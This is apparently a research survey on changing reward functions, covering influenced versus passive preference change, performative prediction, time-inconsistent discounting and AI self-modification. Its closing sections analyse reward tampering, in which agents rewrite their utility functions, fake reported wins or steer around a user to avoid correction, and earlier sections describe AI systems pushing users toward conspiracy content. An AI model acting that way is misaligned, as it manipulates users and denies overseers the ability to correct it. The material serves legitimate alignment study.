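In this model, the agent can cause change, and the reward function can change. But performance is still measured in a single way, by the sum of J_i(π) over future episodes, where J_i(π) is the expected total reward that policy π earns in episode i according to R_i. This is fine for the robot, because its owner wants the same thing throughout. If the episodes were single steps with Bob, the sum would be the real-time objective, and the agent would have the same incentive to influence him.

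### Bob with a change the AI cannot affect

Suppose instead that Bob's change is passive, meaning that the AI's choices don't affect what he thinks. The interaction lasts five steps, and at the third he becomes a conspiracy theorist, perhaps because he has new friends. The AI can still show him conspiracy content or leave him alone, with the same scores as before.

| What the AI does | Real-time total | Total by natural Bob's function | Total by influenced Bob's function |
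|---|---|---|---|
| Never shows the content | −280 | +50 | −500 |
| Shows it from step 3 on | +320 | −280 | +100 |
| Always shows it | +100 | −500 | +500 |

The best policy under the real-time objective leaves Bob alone twice and then shows him the content three times, for 10 + 10 + 100 + 100 + 100 = 320. Its dynamic regret is zero, compared with 600 for never showing the content and 220 for always showing it. Bob's reward function changes in the same way under every policy, so there can be no influence incentive. The natural shifts objective, another of the eight that Carroll and colleagues compare, scores each step by the reward function Bob would have had without the AI, so here it coincides with the real-time objective.

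But the two Bobs still disagree about every step. Natural Bob's reward function gives the "best" policy −280, when another policy would score +50. Influenced Bob's gives it +100, when another policy would score +500. Neither Bob would choose the "best" policy for the whole interaction.

The convention that r_t scores step t avoids this dispute. Natural Bob's function is in the list as r_1 and r_2, and anyone could use it to score step 5, but the objective never does. The convention is obviously right for markets, since Monday's price for an advertising slot applies to Monday's sale, not Friday's. Alice's request to her assistant, however, expressed an opinion about what she would order later, and a time index doesn't capture that difference.

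One reason to follow Bob's current views here is that the AI did not manipulate him, so the designer would not be rewarding it for having produced them. But "passive" only means that this agent did not cause the change. A swindler or an illness might have caused it, and the model does not help people who think Bob's earlier views should count in those cases.

Treating active change as passive ruined the robot, but it can protect Bob. In the original example, the content does change him. An AI that learns to maximize his current reward function, and assumes that any drift is passive, will leave natural Bob alone, because that gives a reward of 10 and showing him the content gives −100. But if the AI shows him the content once while exploring, Bob changes, the content now gives a reward of 100, and the AI keeps showing it. The AI never planned to change him, but it treats the change as drift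 and then keeps him in the changed state.

### When deployment changes the data

A bank that predicts a high risk of default charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, study predictions of this kind, which help to bring about the outcomes they are about. In their framework the data come from a distribution D(φ) that depends on the parameters φ of the model in use. (They write θ, which here stands for cognitive states.) With ℓ(z; φ) for the model's loss on a data point z, they define two kinds of solution:

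- A model is performatively optimal if it minimises E_{z∼D(φ)} ℓ(z; φ), the loss on the data that it brings about itself.
- A model φ_S is performatively stable if no other φ has a lower loss on the data that φ_S brings about, that is, on D(φ_S).

Finding the optimal model requires accounting for the different data that another model would produce, whereas testing a model for stability keeps the data fixed, as a company does when it retrains on last month's records.

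Their example is a biased coin that responds to forecasts. A feature X is either +1 or −1, and the forecast probability of heads is ½ + φX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εφX, where μ is the coin's own bias and ε measures how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Under squared error, the stable model has φ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal one has φ = μ/(1 − 2ε).

When μ = ε = 0.2 and X = +1, the stable model forecasts heads with probability 75%, which matches how often heads come up. The optimal model forecasts 83%, but heads come up 77% of the time. Despite this error, its average loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated forecast makes the coin more lopsided and so easier to predict. The real-time objective has a similar effect when it makes Bob easier to please.

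A different weakness of stability is that the data at a stable point never provide evidence against the model that produced them. A later survey with the same main title, *Performative Prediction* (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. Without those conditions, there may be no stable model. Suppose the model is a single number φ between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 1 when φ is at most ½ and 0 when it is higher. Retraining on the latest outcome then makes φ alternate between 0 and 1 forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, give a real example of such a jump from public schools in Wisconsin, where a student's chance of graduating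 jumps if the predicted chance falls below a cutoff. Schools often use such cutoffs to decide who gets extra help.

Farina and Perdomo's solution is to deploy a model chosen at random from several. They call the mixture stable if no single model would have done better, on average, on the data that the mixture produced. In the example, a coin toss between φ = 0.50 and φ = 0.51 is almost stable. Half the outcomes are 1 and half are 0, the average loss is 0.255, and the best single prediction for those outcomes, 0.5, would have a loss of 0.25. They prove that any no-regret learner (one whose average regret shrinks to zero) produces a stable mixture, however people respond to its predictions. Finding a single stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, a problem with no known efficient method. But *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) shows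 how to turn a stable mixture into a single stable model if the original conditions hold.

*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the idea to decision processes. Deploying a policy π produces an MDP, M(π), with its own transitions P_π and rewards r_π. A policy is stable if it is the best policy for the MDP it produces, and optimal if it earns the most reward when each policy is evaluated in the MDP it produces.

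In Bob's original example, two policies are stable because each, in the long run, produces a Bob whose reward function ranks that policy first. Never influencing him produces natural Bob, and always influencing him produces influenced Bob. Only always influencing him is performatively optimal, because it yields a reward of 100 per step, compared with 10 for never influencing him.

The stability test cross-evaluates policies by using the reward function that one policy produces to score the others, without letting Bob change in response. It checks each policy only against the Bob whom that policy produces, so it doesn't account for natural Bob's objection to constant influence.

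Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, call the optimal policy the "desired" one and criticise earlier work for settling for stability. They give the first algorithm that provably reaches the optimal policy in polynomial time. The guarantee requires that the environment respond smoothly to the policy and that the bonus for keeping the policy random be large relative to that response. "Desired" may suit autonomous driving, one of their examples, but it fits Bob's case badly.

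In *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Mandal (2026) examines how much of this carries over to mixtures of policies, using two notions of stability. A mixture is globally stable if no other policy would have earned more in the environments that the mixture produced. It is locally stable if it passes a weaker test, which weights possible improvements in each state by how often the deployed policies visit that state. Mandal proves that a learner can always approach local stability, with a gap that shrinks like 1/√T, whatever the environment does. Global stability is not always achievable. In one example, a chain of unrewarded states with a good and a bad end state, every mixture falls short of global stability by at least a fixed amount. If there is a limit on how far deployment can shift the transitions, the gap can be reduced to a floor that depends on that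 limit.

None of these results needs any assumption about how the rewards respond. The obstacle to global stability lies in the transitions, however erratically a person's reward function reacts to the policy. Bob's world has only one state, so that obstacle doesn't arise for him. A learner can reach a stable outcome, but the guarantee covers only whether learning settles down, and it would hold even if natural Bob would have hated the outcome.

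### A current test of following changed preferences

An assistant can adapt to a passive change only if it notices it. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models notice such changes. In one example, a user who likes Socratic philosophical discussion becomes a chief executive and from then on wants direct frameworks, but never says so. The assistant has to infer the new preference from the change of job.

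The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 4,300 turns. Each question offers five replies, and only one fits the user's current preference. In 59% of the questions the preference has changed, and one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference. To make the changes realistic, the researchers surveyed 160 people over 13 weeks, before and after events the participants had planned. Participants linked six preferences to each event, and about 17.5% of the events shifted two to five of those preferences by at least three points on a seven-point scale. The simulated life events change preferences 15% of the time.

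Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main comparison, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below 20%, the rate for random guessing. Scores were low partly because the researchers removed the easy questions, keeping only those that five models had all got wrong without seeing the history. There is only modest evidence that change itself made the questions harder. When models were wrong, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time on average, against 25% if errors were spread evenly, and they scored 2.7 percentage points lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Every model showed both patterns, but much of the difficulty clearly lies in finding any preference at all in so long a history.

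In a smaller test, the researchers gave two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, 200 questions with only the relevant conversations. The models scored 27.0% and 58.0%, no better than with the full history (28.5% and 63.5%). Adding one sentence in which the user states the change raised the scores by 22 and 11 points. So the models often failed to infer the new preference even when they had the evidence. On 60 questions, a majority of three human annotators identified the new preference 86.7% of the time, but their task was easier because the researchers told them the old preference and showed them what the user had said about the event.

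The notation of the benchmark's formal model resembles that of a DR-MDP. The user has a state u_t, the reward for a reply depends on u_t, and a life event ℓ_t updates the state by u_t = f(u_{t−1}, ℓ_t). The assistant's replies do not appear in that formula, so all the change is passive by construction. A high score is not evidence that a model wouldn't steer users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy, because the benchmark gives it no opportunity to do so.

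The scoring also follows the convention that r_t scores step t, because the correct reply is always the one that fits the user's current preference. This seems reasonable when the user prefers bullet points to stories. But if Alice were a simulated user, and some event in her life had changed her mind about her diet, ordering the fast food would be the correct reply.

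## How do hyperbolic and other time-inconsistent models explain a change of mind?

People often drop a plan when nothing in their lives has changed. Someone decides on Sunday to start saving on Friday, then spends the money on Friday. A standard explanation in economics is that people give extra weight to immediate rewards, so spending appeals more on Friday than it did on Sunday, when it was five days away. This explanation assumes that the person's reward function stays the same throughout.

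Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a person dividing a fixed stock of consumption over time. At date τ, the person ranks the possible plans by

Φ_τ = ∫ λ(t − τ) · u[C(t), t] dt.

C(t) is consumption at time t, u is the utility it gives at that moment, and λ is a discount function, which weights each moment by how far away it is. As τ moves forward, the weights move with it, but u doesn't change. Strotz's example is the pleasure of drinking champagne on September 26. If the date matters because it is his birthday, its importance belongs in u, since it will matter just as much when it is near. If the pleasure counts for less because it is months away, it will count for more as the date approaches, and only this effect can lead him to change his plan.

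Suppose that in 1956 someone decides how to split their money between 1957 and 1958. The split depends on λ(2)/λ(1), the weight of two years away relative to one year away. If they reconsider in 1957, it depends on λ(1)/λ(0). The two decisions are sure to agree, for these and all other dates, only if each extra year reduces the weight by the same factor, so that λ(t) = γ^t, which is exponential discounting. With any other discount function, the person will abandon the plan in some choices.

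Behavioural research suggests that the weights people give to future rewards fall steeply with delay at first and then level off. A common formula for this is hyperbolic discounting, D(t) = 1/(1 + kt), where k measures impatience. The economist Richard Thaler observed that most people would take one apple today over two tomorrow, but would rather have two apples in 51 days than one in 50. With k = 2, two apples tomorrow are worth 0.67 of an apple today, but two in 51 days are worth about twice as much as one in 50. An exponential discounter can't have both preferences, because choosing one apple today requires γ below ½, and then one apple in 50 days is also worth more than two in 51.

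Economists often use a simpler version called quasi-hyperbolic or β-δ discounting, which values a stream of rewards r_0, r_1, r_2, … at

r_0 + β(δr_1 + δ²r_2 + δ³r_3 + …).

Here δ is an ordinary discount factor, and β, between 0 and 1, is an extra penalty on everything that isn't immediate. If β = 1, this is exponential discounting.

For example, a person with β = 0.5 and δ = 1 can have 6 on day 1 or 10 on day 2.

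| Judged on | 6 on day 1 | 10 on day 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | 3 | 5 |
| Day 1 | 6 | 5 |

On day 0 both rewards lie in the future, so β halves both and the person prefers the larger one. On day 1 β halves only the 10, which makes it worth less than the 6, so the person now prefers the 6. The person has learned nothing in between, and the rewards are still 6 and 10.

### Naive, sophisticated and committed planners

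A naive planner expects on day 0 to wait for the 10, but takes the 6 on day 1. A sophisticated planner predicts this on day 0 but can't prevent it by foresight alone, so they also end up with the 6. On day 0, the 6 they expect to take is worth 3 to them and the 10 is worth 5, so they would pay up to 2 right away for a binding commitment to wait. The naive planner would pay nothing for it, because they already expect to wait. On day 1, a planner who had made the commitment would pay up to 1 to get out of it.

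Strotz called this strategy precommitment and thought it was common. He had his salary paid over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking the money sooner. His other examples include savings clubs with poor returns and, as the strongest case, joining the army. He thought precommitment would be more common still if people were sure of their future tastes and opportunities. Because they are unsure, they also pay to keep their options open.

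Foresight changes behaviour when an early step is worthwhile only if the person follows through. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* gives the example of a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising one step later has a reward of −16, and the benefits one step after that have a reward of 30. With hyperbolic discounting and k = 1, the whole plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. But once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, which is less than the 0 for going home.

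| Planner | What they do | Value, judged at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | joins and exercises | 1 |
| Naive | joins and goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | never joins | 0 |

The committed planner's problem is easy under β-δ discounting. Eshwar (2025), in *Teaching Precommitted Agents*, proves that the best plan is a separately chosen first step, followed forever by the policy that an exponential discounter with factor δ would choose. From the second step on, β multiplies every reward equally, so it can't change their ranking. The planner may therefore favour immediate reward at the first step, but acts patiently after that if something holds them to the plan.

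This also makes the plan easy to learn. Let Q*(s, a) be the exponential discounter's best total after taking action a in state s. The value of a as a first step is then (1 − β)r(s, a) + βQ*(s, a). Eshwar's algorithm estimates Q* by a standard method and updates an estimate of the first-step value alongside it. Both estimates provably converge.

### A game between selves

A sophisticated planner who can't commit has to find the best plan among those they will actually follow, which Strotz called consistent planning. Economists later treated this as a game in which each day's self is a separate player. A solution is an equilibrium between selves, a policy that no self can improve on by deviating today, given that all later selves will follow it.

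Pollak analysed such planners in *Consistent Planning* (1968) and found that, with logarithmic utility, naive and sophisticated savers save the same amount. In the same year, Phelps and Pollak's *On Second-Best National Saving and Game-Equilibrium Growth* applied β-δ weights to a sequence of generations, each of which favours itself over all its descendants. Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied the weights to one person's saving. According to *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* (2026), a key result of that work is that sophisticated savers save too little by the standard of an exponential discounter.

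If there is a last day, one can solve the game backwards, starting with the last self. There may still be several solutions, because a later self may be indifferent between two actions when an earlier self is not. *Partial Identifiability* shows that two sophisticated policies can give the same action different values, and that an even mixture of the two need not be sophisticated.

Without a last day, there may be no equilibrium in which every self acts deterministically. *Reinforcement Learning with Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Eshwar, Motwani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example, an MDP with two states. State 2 gives a reward of 17 and leads back to state 1. In state 1, the patient action gives no reward but always leads to state 2, while the impatient action gives a reward of 2 but leads to state 2 only half the time. Let β = 0.5 and δ = 0.8.

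If all later selves will be patient, a self in state 1 gets 19.0 from the impatient action and 18.9 from the patient one, so it chooses the impatient action. If all later selves will be impatient, being patient today is slightly better, because later selves will be slow to reach state 2. So neither constant patience nor constant impatience is an equilibrium. Tossing a coin on every visit is an equilibrium, since both actions are then worth exactly 18. A naive agent who keeps planning to be patient next time ends up with just under 17.

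So an equilibrium may require randomising even in a very small problem. Cao and Wang (2026), in *Time-Inconsistent MDPs with Entropy Regularization*, prove that a randomised equilibrium also exists with infinitely many states, under conditions that limit how fast rewards can grow. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) proves that randomising isn't needed in one model of repeated choice that economists use to estimate impatience from data. There can also be many equilibria. Krusell and Smith found a continuum of them in a standard model of economic growth, as *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes* recounts. In such cases, an economist who knows that people are sophisticated and exactly how they discount still can't predict what they will do.

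Finding an equilibrium can be hard too. *Markov Decision Processes with Time-Varying Geometric Discounting* (Gan, 2023) treats each time step as a decision maker with its own discount factor and shows that computing an exact equilibrium is EXPTIME-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve in exponential time. Eshwar and colleagues give the first algorithm that looks for an equilibrium by trial and error. They prove that if the algorithm converges, it has found an equilibrium, but they don't prove that it will converge. In their test, a manager who stocks at most two cars learns when to reorder.

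Cao and Wang study policy iteration, which starts from a guess about how later selves will behave, works out today's best response, assumes that every self will respond that way, and repeats. It converges quickly if future rewards count for little, but they also give an example in which it never converges. Each step in a bad state gives a reward of −2, and leaving for certain adds a further −4. The discount weights, an average of two exponential functions, are 1, 0.5, 0.49, 0.485 and so on, which is close to β-δ discounting with β = 0.5. If later selves will mostly stay, the future is worth about −51, so today's self leaves. But if every later self will leave, the future is worth only about −3, so today's self prefers to stay and let tomorrow's self leave. Policy iteration alternates between the two answers forever. With a small bonus that Cao and Wang add for randomising, the example has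 exactly one equilibrium, in which the future is worth almost exactly −4 and today's self is nearly indifferent between staying and leaving.

### Inferring preferences from biased choices

An AI system that watches someone join a gym and go home has to infer their preferences from these choices. If it assumes that people plan consistently, it must treat at least one of the two choices as a mistake. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) instead models planners with false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. It uses Bayesian inference to find the preferences, beliefs and biases that best explain a person's choices. Human volunteers who were shown the same choices also explained them by systematic biases.

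Carroll and colleagues cite this work as an example of what they call the privileged reward objective, which scores every step by a single reward function that someone has picked as correct. For the gym-goer, the obvious pick is the undiscounted reward function. Under that function, joining and exercising is worth −1 − 16 + 30 = 13, so the person should go.

*Partial Identifiability* later showed that the choices may not reveal that reward function. Here are two candidates for a naive gym-goer with the same hyperbolic discounting as before:

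| | Joining | Exercising | After exercising |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reward function | −1 | −16 | +30 |
| Second reward function | +1 | +2 | −6 |

The second would fit someone who likes having the membership card, mildly enjoys exercise and suffers for it afterwards. Under both functions, joining looks exactly 1 better than going home, and exercising then looks exactly 1 worse than going home. The paper assumes that people choose with some noise, and that the chance of each action depends only on such differences. Both functions therefore predict the same probability for each action. But without discounting, exercising is best under the first function, while joining and then going home is best under the second.

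The paper proves that this kind of ambiguity arises in nearly every environment, even with unlimited data and a known discount function. The exception is when the person's discounting over the first step matches the discounting the system will use to advise them. The result applies only to inference from choices. Asking the gym-goer how they feel the day after exercising would resolve the ambiguity in this example.

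### The calendar date as a cognitive state

The two selves in the β-δ example rank the same options differently, much as natural and influenced Bob do. In fact, a discounter fits exactly into a DR-MDP. Let θ be the calendar date, and let the world state also record the date t, so that a reward function can tell when a step takes place. If r is the person's fixed reward function, then

R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = D(t − θ) · r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).

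The transition function adds 1 to θ at every step, whatever the agent does. In the example, R_0 gives 3 for taking the 6 and 5 for waiting, while R_1 gives 6 for taking the 6 and 5 for waiting. No policy is best under both reward functions, so the case is normatively ambiguous. The wish to commit is a cross-evaluation because it uses R_0, the reward function of day 0, to score a step that the person will live through on day 1.

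R_θ must also score steps before θ, so D needs values for the past. Choices don't reveal these values, because nobody can choose what has already happened, but the values do affect whether a policy counts as optimal with respect to θ. If the exponential rule also applies to the past, yesterday's reward counts for 1/γ times as much as today's. All the reward functions are then multiples of one another, and an exponential discounter is never ambiguous. If past rewards instead count the same as today's, even an exponential discounter can disagree with themselves. With γ = 0.8, someone prefers 10 today to 11 tomorrow, because the 11 is worth only 8.8 today, but tomorrow they will wish they had waited.

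The selves disagree, but an AI cannot influence which of them exists. Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the person's reward function if it changes the probabilities of the sequence θ_0, θ_1, θ_2, … compared with the inaction policy, which always does nothing. Here, as with Bob's passive change, every policy gives the same sequence, so no objective can create an influence incentive.

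An AI can still take advantage of the disagreement through timing. Strotz points out that the US Army offered volunteers a furlough starting on the day they enlisted, and that car dealers sold on credit with nothing due for two months. Such offers put the pleasant part first without changing the person's discount function. Commitment devices don't change it either. When Alice's assistant refuses to order fast food, it limits what she can do that evening, but she may want the food as much as ever.

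Carroll and colleagues' initial reward objective weights every step as the person did on day 0, so maximizing it gives the committed planner's policy. Their real-time objective scores each step on the day it happens, when its weight is D(0) = 1, so it equals the undiscounted sum of r. Waiting for the 10 on day 2 is optimal under both. If the choice is instead between 6 today and 10 tomorrow, taking the 6 is optimal under the initial reward objective, while waiting is still optimal under the real-time objective.

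The embedding doesn't work in reverse. Discount weights are never negative, so a discounter's selves all agree on whether an event is good or bad. They disagree only about how to trade off rewards at different dates. No discount function can turn one fixed r into both the −100 that natural Bob assigns to conspiracy content and the +100 that influenced Bob assigns to it.

### When impatience itself can change

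Unlike the date, a person's impatience can be influenced. Hunger alters it, for example, and an app can make its user hungry by showing a picture of food. To represent this, θ can include the current value of β as well as the date.

Suppose β is 0.9 on day 1 unless the app sends a notification, which lowers it to 0.5. Without the notification, waiting for the 10 is worth 9 on day 1, so the person waits. With the notification, waiting is worth 5, so the person takes the 6. The app's actions now change the path of θ, so influence is possible again. A seller who profits from the 6 has a reason to send the notification. An assistant whose score depends on how highly users rate their prospects has a reason to make them more patient, because raising β from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the rating of every future reward by 80% without changing the rewards. Many people would welcome becoming more patient, but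 the assistant would pursue that change even in people who wouldn't.

Strotz already treated patience as something that others can change. He supposed that most people are born overvaluing the near future and that parents and social pressure train them out of it. In some people, he thought, the training only teaches consistent behaviour, and the old impatience returns in occasional binges. In others, he says explicitly, the training changes their tastes. Describing these people requires a θ that depends on upbringing as well as on the date.

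Actions can affect discounting without creating any conflict between selves. Chen and Allen (2025), in *Non-stationary and Varying-discounting Markov Decision Processes for Reinforcement Learning*, let the discount rate for each step depend on the date, the state, the action and the next state. A reward several steps away is multiplied by the rates for all the steps before it, so every earlier evaluation already includes the later rates. If the notification cuts the rate between days 1 and 2 to 0.5, the planner on day 0 also values the 10 at 5 when comparing it with the 6, and agrees that taking the 6 is best. Chen and Allen prove that an optimal policy always exists, and later selves have no reason to abandon it. A conflict arises only if an earlier self uses their own weights to judge what a later, more impatient self does.

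Cao and Wang's model allows such conflicts. Its rewards can depend on the date and state in which someone evaluates them, as well as the date and state in which they arrive. Since actions change the state, they can also change how the person evaluates rewards. The model therefore covers planners whose whole objective changes, as well as planners who discount future rewards.

### Discounting or a change of taste?

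A critic could accuse economists of using discounting to explain away changes of taste. Stigler and Becker's programme of holding tastes fixed lends some support to this, and so does Strotz's wording. Strotz says that a man drops yesterday's plan without any unexpected change in his tastes, because today he is "a different person with a new discount function". The critic can reply that if a different person ranks the same options differently, it is fair to call that a change of taste.

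Strotz also stretched the idea to explain a long list of habits that he attributed to poor Americans, from overheating their homes when they have money for coal to having many children. The writers he cited blamed such habits on anxiety about low and irregular incomes. Strotz objected that anxiety could just as well have explained miserliness. But he remarked in a footnote that a discount function that rises with distance would produce misers, so his own theory can also explain both the habits and miserliness if the shape of the discount function is left open.

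The case for discounting is much stronger once the shape of the discount function is fixed. With β below 1, the model predicts that people will switch only towards the sooner reward, and that those who foresee the switch will give something up to prevent it. It also predicts that the old preference will return when both options are far away. The person who has just taken the 6 on day 1 will still choose 10 on day 12 over 6 on day 11. The model makes all these predictions with two parameters, β and δ. A model that allows any reward function on any date can fit every possible sequence of choices, so it predicts nothing without limits on how θ can change.

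Alice's assistant could test the last prediction by asking her, on the evening she orders fast food, what she would like to eat next month. If she says healthy food, discounting is enough to explain the order. If she says fast food, something other than the closeness of dinner has changed. Discounting would not be enough to explain Influenced Bob's choice, since he wants conspiracy content next month as much as today.

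Even a reversal that passes the test may have another cause. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (2026) explains such reversals by discount factors that vary at random. Suppose someone's weight on the next day is 0.5 or 0.9 with equal probability. Looking ahead, they expect an average weight of 0.7, so they prefer the 10, worth 7, to the 6. On an impatient day, the 10 is worth only 5 and they take the 6. If they regard their future moods as legitimate, as in Chen and Allen's model, they won't want to commit to the 10, because keeping the choice open is worth 7.5 on average. They would get the 6 on impatient days and the 10, then worth 9, on patient ones. A β-δ planner would rather give up the same choice. An assistant therefore can't tell from reversals alone which kind of person it is dealing with, and a commitment that helps one would harm the other. The paper's findings on credit also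 appear to conflict with earlier work in which people with present bias borrow too much.

Strotz doubted that it makes sense to defer to "the" consumer when the consumer is a different person at every moment. He did suggest, as a practical matter, trusting people to divide resources among future dates when none of them is close, and letting them bind themselves a couple of years ahead. In the β-δ example, this means following the preference of the self on day 0. The rule is reasonable when the selves disagree only because a date is close, since they agree about distant dates. It doesn't settle the disagreement between natural and influenced Bob, who differ just as sharply about what he should see in two years' time.

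## What does a planner do when it foresees that its own objective will change?

A hyperbolic discounter may foresee that it will rank its options differently tomorrow, but it can't prevent the change, because the passage of time causes it. An AI agent may have more control. If it can edit the program that computes its reward, or if it takes its objective from a person it talks to, its actions today can affect what it tries to achieve tomorrow.

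Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, because its future versions are more likely to achieve a goal if they still have it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes this argument and finds that it holds only for agents that evaluate the future in a particular way.

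### Three ways to value the future

In their model, each action has two parts, a_t = (ǎ_t, u_{t+1}), where ǎ_t is what the agent does in the world and u_{t+1} is the utility function it will have at the next step. The utility function serves as a reward function and scores each step between 0 and 1. An agent that keeps its current utility function chooses u_{t+1} = u_t. The model is designed to overestimate the agent's powers. It assumes the agent can make any change at any time and knows what each change will do.

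The paper compares three kinds of agent. In the formulas, h_k is the history up to the end of step k, γ is the discount factor, and the sums run over k from the present step t onwards.

- A hedonistic agent maximises E[Σ γ^(k−t) u_{k+1}(h_k)]. It scores each future step with the utility function it will have by the end of that step.
- An ignorant agent maximises E[Σ γ^(k−t) u_t(h_k)]. It scores every future step with its current utility function, and it assumes that its current policy will choose all its future actions.
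- A realistic agent maximises the same sum as an ignorant one, but it predicts its future actions correctly, from the policies it will actually have by then.

The paper's example is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface. A bug lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it has ten games to play and a win scores 1. It wins 60% of its games if it cares about winning and 5% if it doesn't. Without discounting, the agents value their options as follows:

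| Agent | Leaving the utility function alone | Using the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 |

The hedonistic agent uses the bug to switch to the constant function, which scores 1 at every step. Everitt and colleagues prove that always making this switch is optimal for any hedonistic agent, since no higher score is possible. Here the real-time objective is applied to the agent's own goals. In the worst case, the agent then acts only to survive and keep receiving this score, which could make it hard to stop.

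The ignorant agent is indifferent to changes in its objective because it expects to keep pursuing its current goal whatever it does to itself. It may therefore destroy that goal by accident, much as a Mars rover might damage its own computer by driving into a rock. Like the naive planner, it wrongly assumes that its later selves will follow today's plan.

The realistic agent, like a sophisticated planner, foresees that a future self with nothing to gain from winning would rarely win, so it doesn't exploit the bug. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) showed that an agent won't change its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. The 2016 theorem also covers changes that would leave the agent no better or worse off. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every later policy it adopts will choose actions that are optimal under its original utility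 function. It can still rewrite itself to run faster. It might also hack the chess program to report wins it hasn't earned, because that changes the information its utility function receives, not the function itself.

Self-modification is "harmless" for realistic agents, as the paper's abstract puts it, only if the original utility function was right. If the designers made a mistake in it, the agent will resist their attempts to fix it. If they meant the function to change as the agent learned more, the agent has a reason to modify itself to stop learning.

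### Optimising the current reward function

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, look for designs that avoid both problems. They distinguish the intended reward function, which the designers have in mind, from the implemented one, which is usually a program on a nearby computer. The user can correct the implemented function, but the agent may also be able to alter it or avoid the correction. Write R_{θ_t} for the function implemented at step t. At step k, a standard reinforcement learning agent maximises the expected value of

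Σ_{t>k} R_{θ_t}(s_t),

which gives it a reason to tamper with later reward functions. Under current-RF optimisation (RF stands for reward function), it instead maximises the expected value of

Σ_{t>k} R_{θ_k}(s_t).

The agent scores the whole future with the reward function it has when it makes its plan. Everitt and colleagues trace this idea to Schmidhuber's work on programs that rewrite their own code.

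If the user changes the reward function along the way, such an agent will act inconsistently over time. It might carry rocks into a storage area for a while, then carry them out again to make room for diamonds. The paper names two versions of the design by how they treat this time inconsistency (TI). A TI-considering agent predicts that its later selves will follow later reward functions, and plans accordingly. A TI-ignoring agent plans as if the current reward function would choose all its future actions.

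The paper compares them in a grid world with rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds in the goal area and no rocks, but the first implemented reward function gives +1 for a rock and −1 for a diamond. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects these values. The agent can also flip them itself by stepping on certain tiles.

A simplified version has one rock and one diamond, and the agent can take three routes. The short path past the user leaves ten steps for scoring, walking around the user leaves nine, and going by way of the tile that flips the diamond's value to +1 leaves eight.

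| Path | Standard agent | TI-considering agent | TI-ignoring agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past the user | +10 | −10 | +10 |
| Around the user | +9 | +9 | +9 |
| Over the diamond tile | +16 | 0 | +8 |

The standard agent tampers because once rocks and diamonds are both worth +1, it can earn 2 per step by storing both. The TI-considering agent predicts that after a correction it would store the diamond for ten steps, which its current function scores at −10, so it avoids the user. The TI-ignoring agent predicts that it will keep storing the rock whichever path it takes, so it takes the shortest one. The user corrects it, and it then stores the diamond, as the designers wanted. In the original grid world, both TI agents also leave the tiles alone, and again only the TI-considering agent avoids the user.

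The TI-ignoring agent doesn't seek correction, though. If the user stood on the nine-step path and the ten-step path were clear, the agent would take the ten-step path and never discover its mistake.

The agent is ignorant of its later selves in the same way that the 2016 paper treated as a defect. An agent that sees no harm in losing its goal may damage itself, but it will also let someone else change the goal. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the versions depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. As long as nobody is sure that the reward function is right, letting the user change it seems more important.

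Some standard algorithms may already behave in one of these ways. SARSA, which learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may be TI-considering. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will take the best available action at every later step, may be TI-ignoring.

### Why only one version guards its reward function

The paper uses causal influence diagrams to explain the difference. In these diagrams, decisions, states, reward functions and rewards are nodes, and arrows show direct causal influence. Changing a variable can be a means to more reward only if arrows lead from one of the agent's decisions, through that variable, to a reward that the agent is trying to maximise.

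The standard agent can affect its reward through the chain first action → next reward function → next reward. Current-RF optimisation breaks this chain because the next reward function no longer computes the rewards the agent optimises. But the TI-considering agent still has a longer chain: first action → next reward function → next action → later state → reward, as scored by the first function. If it leaves the reward function unchanged, its next action will also serve the first function. In the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, the first function also determines the next action, so no arrow runs from the next reward function to that action and the agent has no chain to exploit.

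A missing chain rules out an incentive, but an incentive can also be absent when the chain exists. For example, an agent whose reward function already gives every state the maximum score has nothing to gain from tampering. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites both of these papers for the broader claim that an agent has a formally derived incentive to modify any human enforcement process that stands between it and its goal. That holds for many designs, but a TI-ignoring agent has no such incentive if the paper's assumptions are true.

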